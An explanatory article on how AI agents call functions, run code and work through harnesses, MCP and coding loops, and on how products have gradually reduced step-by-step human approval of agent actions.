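# How function calling, code execution and always-on coding bots let AI systems act without human sign-off

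## What turns a language model into something that acts?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions, receive the results and continue towards a goal. Agents write and repair software, search the web and keep company websites up to date. They increasingly work for long stretches without anyone approving the individual steps.

The language model at the centre of an agent is a program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are both built around one. On its own, a model cannot open a file or send an email, and producing the sentence "delete the folder" does not delete the folder. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its announcement of the first add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services, that a model can only "emit text" and that some other process has to follow any instructions the text contains.

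Engineers now call that other process a harness. It is an ordinary program that sends the model text, executes the model's requests, returns the results and enforces limits. The operations it makes available are called tools, and include web searches, database queries and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The phrase "harness engineering" only became common in February 2026, though people had been writing harnesses for years.

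A harness can be very small. The simplest one in the study, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the shell. It scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size on a standard test of software repair, though the comparison mixes different models. Anyone with access to a capable model can therefore turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Larger harnesses mostly add safety controls, error recovery and cost management.

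### The basic cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the input text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

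The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex resends the conversation each time, including every earlier tool request and its output. The agent's apparent memory is this transcript, which the harness maintains. The transcript grows with every step. When it nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which can omit instructions from early in the conversation.

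Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes one small job from start to finish. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a short program that checks whether another program works correctly.

1. The harness sends the model the request along with a list of tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, finds three failures and adds the output to the transcript.
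2. The model, now with the failures in its input, requests the contents of two files: the faulty code and the tests for it. The harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to the code and then another run of the tests. The harness makes the change and runs them. All three pass.
4. The model replies with a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug. The reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

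The model proposed each action and the harness executed it, so the model never touched a file directly. The harness then fed the result back automatically, which let the model continue without any input from the programmer after the first message. The same loop works for much bigger jobs. Bolin says the model could make hundreds of tool requests before handing control back to the user.

By default, the system stops only when the model replies without requesting a tool. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. In the example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the system before the edit. Anthropic warns that without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

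The harness can also reject a request. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. The author of the harness therefore controls the agent's actions by deciding what happens between a request and its execution.

### Where a person can sign off

Sign-off is a person's decision to let an action, a plan or a finished piece of work take effect. The most familiar kind happens in the gap just described, where the harness holds each action until someone approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Answering these prompts takes attention, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users can't start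 a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for permission.

A person can instead approve the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code, writes a proposal and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that difference must come from the design, since rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for changes to it. Still, a plan arrives once, in plain language, when the user is paying attention.

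A person can also sign off after the agent has finished its work. In software, this usually means reviewing a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, before merging it into the main version. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that pull requests from Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting site GitHub, start as drafts and need human approval, and that the developer who requested the work cannot approve it. The reviewer judges the result and may not know what steps the agent took. This review protects the main version of the code, but it cannot stop an email that the agent sent while working. Undoing an agent's actions has similar limits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that the program can rewind its own file edits but not its effects on remote databases or live services.

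Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. A Claude Code user can press Escape to cancel whatever is running, or type a correction that the model receives once the current tool calls finish. The agent proceeds unless someone objects, instead of waiting for approval, so the safeguard depends on how closely the user is watching. Experienced users still seem to move towards it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, describes them approving fewer single steps while interrupting more often.

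"Without human sign-off" can mean that any one of these is missing, and the differences are large. A run is unattended if no one approves actions while the agent is working, even if someone accepted a plan beforehand or reads the result afterward.

Products remove human sign-offs one at a time. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can accept it and let a separate model allow or block later actions, or accept it and still review every edit. According to Anthropic, the vehicle-automation company Nuro runs research agents overnight with no one approving their steps, and people review the pull requests in the morning.

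Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that an agent at Vercel, a web-hosting company, now handles the final steps, reviewing and merging most of the pull requests in a code repository that receives over 400 a week. Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* describes a click, separate from the review itself, that lets automated workflows run on Copilot's changes. The click exists because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. A project can remove the requirement for this click and keep the review.

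Researchers have tried to put all this on a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
- **Collaborator:** the two plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads but seeks the user's feedback and preferences.
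- **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-step one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment.

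Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can pause for permission at every step, while a crude one can run all day unsupervised. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator and never stops has a lot of autonomy but little agency. That distinction seems right, and it explains why the number of approvals is a poor measure of risk without a list of the tools. Their levels of autonomy fit real products less neatly. People are something like observers while Nuro's agents work overnight, then become approvers of everything in the morning, so it helps to ask which sign-off is missing as well as what level of autonomy the agent has.

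### From looking things up to working in the background

The loop began as a research technique. In the October 2022 paper *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues showed a large Google model a few worked examples in which written "thoughts" alternate with actions and their results. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer.

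ReAct beat reasoning without tools on a fact-checking test, 60.9% to 56.3%, but scored slightly lower on questions that require several steps, 27.4% to 29.4%. The researchers sorted a sample of failures on the multi-step questions by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without tools and none with ReAct. Some ReAct runs failed in a different way, by getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

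Why ReAct prompting helped is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success on step-by-step tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to mixing thought and action. Barbaste and colleagues find that most current agents are still built on the ReAct loop.

Four months after ReAct, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to train a model to call tools in *Toolformer*. They had a fairly small model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, executed the calls, and kept only those that made the following words easier to predict. They kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the prediction error when the model has both the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the errors with no call at all or with a call and no result, and τ is a threshold. They then trained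 the model on the text with the remaining calls.

When the finished model produces the symbol that marks a call, text generation pauses, outside software runs the tool and inserts the answer, and generation resumes. Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. Their five tools, which included a calculator, a calendar and a translator, only returned information, so there was nothing for a person to approve.

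That changed on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI began giving a small group of users access to ChatGPT plugins. Outside companies such as Expedia and Instacart supplied the first ones, and OpenAI described booking flights and ordering food as future uses. OpenAI restricted the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet access. The company's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails.

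Plugins were a ChatGPT feature, but on 13 June 2023 OpenAI offered the underlying ability to any developer, as *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes. A developer lists the available functions. OpenAI trained the model to detect when one is needed and to reply with a structured message containing the function's name and arguments. For example, a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a call to send_email with an address and a message body. In *OpenAI*, a note from the same day, Willison (2023) pointed out that the developer's own code executes the function, and described the feature as effectively ReAct with models trained to do it.

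OpenAI advised but did not require developers to ask users for confirmation before an action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. A system without the confirmation step worked just as well and ran faster, and developers have been able to leave out human sign-off ever since.

Agents took hold in programming. Researchers built SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that a system has to resolve from end to end, and then SWE-agent, which gave models special commands for viewing and editing files. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. In the same year, agents began working in the background. On 28 October, GitHub announced in *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) that a developer could mention Copilot in a comment and leave. The agent did the work alone, opened a separate pull request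 and requested a review. The developer's original stayed unchanged until someone merged the changes, so people still approved the result but no longer approved each step.

Both became optional in 2026. Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer for Claude Code as a research preview in March, and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. GitHub extended the idea to finished work on 1 September. Administrators can now let Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires before merging (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files.

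## How does a model call a function?

A model usually writes a function call in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields and their values. In the example used here, a small online shop lets a model answer customer emails and issue refunds for lost orders. The JSON for its refund tool, shown at each stage, follows the format in OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*. Other companies use different field names for much the same parts.

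### One refund, step by step

The developer first gives the model the tool's name, a plain-language explanation of it and a JSON Schema for its arguments. JSON Schema is a standard notation for stating which fields a piece of JSON may contain, what type of value each takes and which are required.

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for a lost order. Not for returns.",
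  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {"type": "integer"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The harness sends this description to the model together with an email in which customer 1047 complains that a $30 lamp never arrived. OpenAI's software inserts the description into the model's input as text. The code that pays out refunds stays with the shop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that Claude also receives only the schema and later the result, never the implementation. The model therefore depends on the description being accurate. If a tool named preview_refund actually paid out money, nothing in the model's input would show it.

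The model can reply with ordinary text, such as a question for the customer, or with a call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"customer_id\": 1047, \"amount\": 30}"
}
```

The model has only produced a few dozen tokens that form a request, so no money has moved yet. The harness then reads the function name, unpacks and checks the arguments, and runs the shop's refund code with them.

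Once the payment has gone through, the harness reports back. It repeats the call_id to show which call the result belongs to.

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"refunded\", \"amount\": 30}"
}
```

The harness then runs the model again on an input that contains the tool description, the email, the model's own call and the result. The model might write to the customer that the refund is on its way, or it might request another tool, which repeats the cycle. The result is the model's only evidence that the refund happened. If the harness returned "refunded" without paying anyone, the model would still tell the customer to expect the money.

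The shop's harness can resend the whole exchange each time, as Codex does, or send the ID of the previous response and have OpenAI supply the stored history.

Some tools run on the model company's computers instead of the developer's. When Claude uses Anthropic's own web search, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results to the model. The model can search several times before the developer's program receives anything. The developer usually can't approve each search, but can inspect them afterwards because the response lists them. Anthropic limits the number of rounds, and when the model reaches the limit, it pauses until the developer sends the conversation back.

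### Free and forced choices

By default, the model chooses whether to call a tool and how many calls to make. OpenAI's tool_choice setting lets developers override this by requiring at least one call, forcing a call to a particular function or preventing calls. Developers can also restrict a request to a list of allowed tools. The shop could offer only lookup tools until the agent has found the lost order, then allow refunds.

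Forcing a call is risky when the input lacks required information. If the developer forces the model to call issue_refund for an email that contains no customer number, the model still has to put an integer in the customer number field.

A single reply can contain several calls. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model calls functions to look up the temperatures in Paris and Bogotá and to email Bob. A harness can run these calls at the same time and use the identifiers to match each result to its call. The weather lookups are harmless, but nobody can unsend the email, so a harness that asks for approval has to treat each call separately. Developers who prefer one call at a time can switch parallel calls off.

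### What keeps the format reliable

A language model could in principle produce any text, but a harness can act only on calls it can parse. Training makes most calls correct. OpenAI presents tool descriptions in a syntax its models were trained on. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, including the shell, a text editor and a browser, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than with a developer's own version of the same tool. A developer's own text editor may therefore give worse results, even if its design is neater.

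Training also teaches a model to mark where a call begins. Toolformer did this with a symbol in 2023. Model developers now commonly reserve special tokens for this, vocabulary entries that ordinary text does not produce, so that software can tell a real call from a sentence about one. Developers who use a model over the internet rarely see these markers. Anthropic's software, for example, returns the call as a separate block and gives "tool_use" as the reason the model stopped.

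None of this guarantees that the arguments fit the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without further safeguards, Claude might supply the word "two", or a 2 in quotation marks, which many programs treat as text.

Strict mode, which both companies offer, prevents this by restricting the tokens that the model can produce. Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which strings are valid. At each step the model assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary. The software uses the grammar to find the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

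p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), where t is in A and the sum runs over all tokens s in A.

Suppose the model has just produced the field name "passengers" and a colon. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would begin a string such as "two", 0.3 to the digit 2 and 0.1 to the digit 3. The field takes an integer, so the grammar excludes the quotation mark. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, raises the probability of the digit 2 to 0.75 and that of the digit 3 to 0.25.

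In strict mode, Anthropic guarantees that a call names a real tool and that its arguments match the schema. OpenAI recommends always using strict mode and promises only a best effort without it. OpenAI's strict mode requires developers to mark every field as required, so an optional field must accept the value null, meaning "nothing here". If the developer forgets to allow null, the model must fill in the field even if it lacks the information.

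### When a valid call is wrong

Anthropic tells developers that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry tool calls. This is true only for wrong types and missing fields. If the model had written 1074 instead of 1047, the refund call would still have passed every check described so far, because 1074 is also an integer. The shop would have paid the wrong customer, and the result message would have looked the same.

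Better tool design prevents some of these errors. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their software already has. If the customer has logged in, the shop's code can supply the customer number, so the model can't get it wrong. OpenAI also recommends schemas that rule out invalid calls. A light-switch function with separate "on" and "off" fields allows a call that sets both to true, which a single field would prevent.

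Schemas also leave conventions such as date formats unspecified, so a plain text field for a due date accepts both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in internal tests. It lists wrong tools and incorrect arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. A model that confuses those two could send a private message to a whole department.

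Some mistakes appear only when the tool runs, and the model then needs to receive the error message. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a design proposal for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects tools to models, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. A schema can require the right date format but not a future date. When a user of the code editor Cursor gave only a day and month, the model typically supplied a date in 2024. The model never received the error, so it sent the same request three times.

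The standard now separates faults in the request itself, such as an unknown tool, from errors that arise when a tool handles its input. Applications should pass the second kind to the model. An error modelled on the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, looks like this:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "That departure date has already passed. Today is 8 August 2025."
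    }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

The error message includes today's date, which the model lacked, so the model can correct the year and try again. The proposal lists completing tasks without human intervention as a reason for the change, and agents can continue alone in large part because of error messages like this one. But the mistaken refund to customer 1074 produces no error message, because the call succeeds. An employee could catch that mistake by comparing the call with the email, and so could a few lines of code that check whether customer 1074 has a lost order worth $30.

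### How often models get it right

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present a widely used test of these skills. They say a standard test had been difficult to create because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid and to collect realistic functions in large numbers. To judge validity, BFCL compares the structure of each call with the expected one instead of running every tool, which lets the test cover thousands of functions. The best models did very well on single questions but struggled more with long conversations and with tasks that required them to remember earlier information.

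The current version, the fourth, gives those harder skills most of the weight. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, the overall score combines five parts:

| Part of the test | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agentic tasks, such as web search and memory | 40% |
| Conversations with several turns | 30% |
| "Live" functions, which users contributed | 10% |
| "Non-live" functions, which the researchers assembled | 10% |
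| Irrelevance: making no call when no function fits | 10% |

A model with perfect marks on the last three parts and none on the others would score only 30. On 26 October 2026 the site listed 56 model variants, scoring between 7.2 and 77.5. The top score dates from April, and the site has no record of who ran the test or which harness they used. It is a rough indication at best, and a poor guide to models released since April.

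Scores also depend heavily on how much the prompt spells out. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark for very small models that run on ordinary processors, states the desired tool and every value in each prompt. A model that passes can copy information into a valid call, but it may be unable to work out which customer an email is about. The paper presents the benchmark as a check on syntax and arguments, not a measure of complete agents. It contrasts this with τ-bench, in which an agent has to follow a company's policies while talking to a user, and with HammerBench, which includes incomplete requests and users who change their minds. Wrong parameter names were a prominent cause of failure on HammerBench. Strict mode is well suited to preventing those errors, but it can't stop a model from misunderstanding a policy.

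### One standard, thousands of tools

The shop wrote its own refund tool, but most services an agent might use belong to other companies. Without a standard, each AI application needs a separate connection to each service, so ten applications and a hundred services could need 1,000 connections. With a shared standard, each application and each service only has to implement the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations.

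Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024, as the Agentic AI Foundation recounts. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools and executes calls to them. The AI application contains an MCP client, which acts as part of the harness. The client sends the server a request named tools/list. The server replies with a name, a description and a JSON Schema for each tool, the same ingredients as in the shop's example, and the client passes them to the model. When the model produces a call, the client forwards it in a form that every MCP server can read. If a delivery company offered a tool for tracking parcels, the shop's agent could look for the missing lamp like this:

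```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "track_parcel",
    "arguments": {"parcel_number": "LM-20418"}
  }
}
```

The server looks up the parcel and returns the answer to the client, which adds it to the model's input, so the model never contacts the server directly.

The client requests the list while the program is running, so developers don't have to write the tool descriptions into the application. A server can also notify the client that it has new tools, and the client then fetches the updated list. An agent can therefore gain abilities that did not exist when its owner set it up. Under the specification, clients are to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. Hostile tools are a separate security problem.

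The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so each request has to carry everything the server needs. If an agent fills a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier such as bsk_a1b2c3, which the model has to repeat in later calls and could get wrong. The specification recommends that servers with user accounts check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

Use of MCP has grown quickly. The July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase during the year and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Download counts include automated installations, so they greatly overstate the number of people using MCP. In an endorsement included in the release announcement, Tina Schuchman of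 Microsoft credits MCP with taking the company's Foundry platform from dozens of integrations to thousands. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, gives a more telling figure in the same announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

MCP leaves human sign-off to whoever builds the application. The specification says that there "should" always be a person able to deny tool calls, and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts. It uses "must" for other requirements, such as servers validating inputs, and explicitly leaves the design of user interaction open. An agent can therefore run unattended overnight and still meet every mandatory requirement.

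A server can also request confirmation itself. It answers a call with a request for more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's response attached. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, expects to use this before a tool creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data. The response arrives as more JSON from the client, so the safeguard depends on the client having actually asked someone.

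### Too many tools

Every tool description takes up space in the context window, and developers pay for its tokens as input. Anthropic describes an agent with five MCP servers: GitHub, the messaging service Slack and three monitoring services. Together they offer 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. Slack's 11 tools account for about 21,000 of those tokens, so the length of the descriptions matters as well as their number. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

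Long lists also lead to worse choices. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude picks the right tool less often once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. OpenAI's soft suggestion is to start each turn with fewer than 20.

The usual remedy is tool search. The developer marks most tools as deferred, which keeps their descriptions out of the model's context, and leaves a search tool in place. When the model needs something else, it searches the catalogue:

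```json
{
  "type": "server_tool_use",
  "name": "tool_search_tool_regex",
  "input": {"pattern": "weather", "limit": 10}
}
```

Anthropic's software searches the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments for the pattern. It then adds the full descriptions of the matching tools, five by default, to the model's input, and the model calls a tool as usual. A catalogue can hold up to 10,000 deferred tools.

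In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal MCP tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5. OpenAI tested its own version on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers and, as VentureBeat reported, used 47% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. The two companies used different models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. But accuracy rose less for the newer Claude model and not at all for OpenAI's, which suggests that stronger models handle long lists of tools better. If so, saving tokens would be the main reason to search.

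Anthropic already turns on tool search by default in its kit for building agents, and GitHub offers it in the command-line version of Copilot. Searching adds a step and can miss a relevant tool. If a developer names a tool query_db_orders and describes it only as "Execute order query", a search for "customer" will not find it, and the agent may carry on as if no such tool existed.

Tool results can fill the context window too. Anthropic describes a manager who asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary function calls, the model requests each person's expenses, receives more than 2,000 line items and has to add them up itself. Anthropic instead lets the model write a short program that calls the tools, does the sums and returns only the names of the two or three people who overspent.

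On complex research tasks, this method cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding internal information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a set of general assistant tasks. The method is also faster because the model does not have to run again after every call.

The developer's software still receives each of those calls, labeled as coming from the program, so it could hold any of them for approval. But approving 20 expense lookups one by one would take a person most of the time that the program saved.

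## Why does running code widen what a model can do?

A model that can write a program to total 20 people's expenses can write programs for other jobs too. With a fixed list of functions, a developer has to foresee every action. The shop's agent can issue refunds because someone wrote issue_refund, but it can't correct a delivery address unless someone also writes a function for that. A shell or an interpreter (software that runs code in a language such as Python) removes this limit, because the developer supplies one tool that accepts any code and the model writes the code for each action.

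With a single tool that runs code, an agent can rename a thousand photos, convert a spreadsheet or delete a database. What it can do depends on the installed software, the files it can reach and the permissions of the account it runs under, so you can learn very little about its abilities from a list of its tools.

### One job done both ways

Suppose a company keeps 500 invoices in separate files and asks an agent to find any that a supplier has sent twice. Each file is about 400 tokens long, and a call to read one takes about 50.

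If the agent has only a read_file function, the model has to request all 500 files and compare them itself. The finished transcript contains 500 × 450 = 225,000 tokens, more than some context windows can hold. The harness resends the transcript after every step, so if the model requests one file at a time, it processes a total of 450 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 56 million tokens.

With an interpreter, the model can open one invoice to learn the format and then write a script:

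```python
import json, pathlib
from collections import defaultdict

groups = defaultdict(list)
for path in pathlib.Path("invoices").glob("*.json"):
    inv = json.loads(path.read_text())
    key = (inv["supplier"], inv["number"], inv["amount"])
    groups[key].append(path.name)

for key, files in groups.items():
    if len(files) > 1:
        print(key, files)
```

The script groups the invoices by supplier, number and amount, then prints every group that contains more than one file. The model receives only those few lines.

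| Method | Tool calls | Times the model runs | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one file at a time | 500 | 501 | about 56 million |
| Request 50 files in each reply | 500 | 11 | about 1.2 million |
| Read one file, then run a script | 2 | 3 | about 1,200 |

These figures leave out the request, the tool descriptions and the list of file names. Model companies usually charge less for repeated input, so the gap in cost is smaller than the gap in tokens. Larger batches would narrow the gap further, but they can fail. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but made all 100 when it used a script.

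A developer could match the script's efficiency by writing a function called find_duplicate_invoices. But if the company then asked which suppliers had raised their prices since March, the developer would have to write another function, whereas an agent with an interpreter could write a new script itself. The agent can also save its scripts and reuse them, as Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* suggests, so its collection of tools grows without a developer's involvement.

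The script can miss duplicates. It treats "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" as different suppliers, while a model reading both invoices would probably notice the match. It also skips, without warning, any invoice that isn't a .json file. Since the model never reads most of the invoices, it may report that there are no duplicates even though the script skipped 40 scanned invoices.

When a model acts by running a script, one approval covers everything the script does. Ten lines of Python take less time to check than 500 requests, but only for someone who reads Python. A person who wants to approve each call that Claude's code makes has about four minutes to answer before the call fails, according to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*. Strict mode, which guarantees that arguments fit the schema, is unavailable for tools called from code.

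### What the experiments found

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence. In its method, CodeAct, the model writes every action as Python. An interpreter runs the code, and the output or error message becomes the model's next input. The researchers expected an improvement because models have seen far more code in training than tool calls in any particular format, and because code has loops, conditions and variables, which let a single action combine several tools.

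The researchers tested these reasons separately on 17 models. To isolate the effect of familiarity, they asked for single tool calls, where loops don't help, and compared Python with JSON and with text in a fixed format. For most models, Python did about as well as the alternatives or better, though JSON also worked well with the commercial models.

"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models on 82 tasks, in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, that usually require several calls to several tools. The models called the tools using code, text or JSON. Each model had up to ten turns per task and no worked examples, and its answer had to match the correct one exactly. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with code and more than 7.5 with the other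 formats. Code produced the highest or joint-highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best openly available model solved no more than 16% of the tasks and did slightly better with JSON than with code.

CodeAct therefore helped most when the model could already program well, and later results fit that pattern. Patel and colleagues compared code with JSON on 309 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of 14 models, and GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the characters \n where a line break belonged, which caused syntax errors in longer scripts. The tools in this test only recorded their arguments, so it measured whether models wrote calls correctly, not whether they could finish a job.

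*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested models on whole jobs, some involving invoices, in a simulated company with 42 tools. Rai fixed the analysis plan before the main runs and judged success by the state of the company afterwards, not by the model's report. With code, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2%, and its token use fell from 26,602 to 4,362 per task. Nemotron-3-Nano's success rate rose from 36.1% to 55.5%, with 90% fewer tokens. A third model, Gemma-4-26B, improved by only 2.5 points, which could be chance.

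Rai then removed the notes that told the models what each tool returns. Nemotron fell to 16.0% and Gemma to 66.4%, both well below their results with ordinary calls, while Qwen barely changed. This is probably because a script has to process results that the model has not seen yet, so a wrong guess about a field name breaks it. With ordinary calls, the model reads each result before it decides on the next step. The shop's description of issue_refund lists the arguments but not the result, which is fine for ordinary calls but would be a handicap in a script.

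The savings vary a lot by task. The often-repeated drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 in Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* is a single example chosen to show the benefit. In Anthropic's broader tests, code cut input tokens by 38% on project-management tasks with 75 tools and left accuracy unchanged. On customer-service tasks, where the model usually makes one or two calls and then has to reason about the answer, code cost 8% more and did not improve scores.

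For an agent that already has a shell, the choice of format matters even less. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, gave Claude Code and Codex either their full set of tools, little more than a shell, or a single tool for running code. Success rates stayed within three percentage points across the three setups. When repairing software with only the code tool, Codex cost 20% less than with its usual tools, while Claude Code cost 14% more, though the second difference was not statistically significant. A model gains most from having any general way to run code, and the exact form of the tool then mostly affects cost.

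### How a coding agent repairs a program

Coding agents use this freedom most fully. Suppose customers of the online shop report that a $30 lamp costs $24.30 with a 10% discount code instead of $27. The shop's repository, the folder holding its code and change history, contains thousands of files.

1. **Search.** The agent searches the repository for the word "discount" and gets a list of files and line numbers.
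2. **Read.** It opens the likeliest files and finds that the basket and the checkout each take off 10%.
3. **Edit.** It removes the discount from the basket.
4. **Run the tests.** One of them fails:

```
FAILED tests/test_basket.py::test_basket_shows_discounted_price
E   assert 30.0 == 27.0
1 failed, 212 passed
```

5. **Read the error and repeat.** The basket now shows customers the full price. The agent restores the discount there, removes it from the checkout and runs the tests again. All 213 pass.

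Coding agents usually search code with simple methods. Barbaste and colleagues found that the eleven agents they studied rely on ordinary text search, file-name patterns and tools that parse the structure of a program. Code suits this approach because a function has the same name everywhere it appears. None of the agents finds code with embeddings, the lists of numbers representing a text's meaning that many AI products use to find documents.

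The failed test revealed a requirement missing from the request. An earlier programmer had decided that the basket should show the discounted price and had written a test for it. The error identified the file, the expected value and the actual value. Other failures are just as specific. When a script uses an undefined variable, the result described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* includes the variable's name and a non-zero return code, which conventionally signals that a program has failed.

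Most work has no equivalent of a software test. The shop's mistaken refund produced no error message, and no command will list the unconvincing paragraphs in a report. A software test usually takes seconds or minutes, needs no person, and can run fifty times without affecting a customer. An agent can therefore correct many of its own coding mistakes while its user is asleep, which is a large part of why unattended agents became popular in programming first.

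Agents use this feedback heavily. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, analysed 7,745 logs of agents repairing real software and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The average ranged from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and model. About 58% of the runs succeeded, and runs late in a task succeeded more often than early ones.

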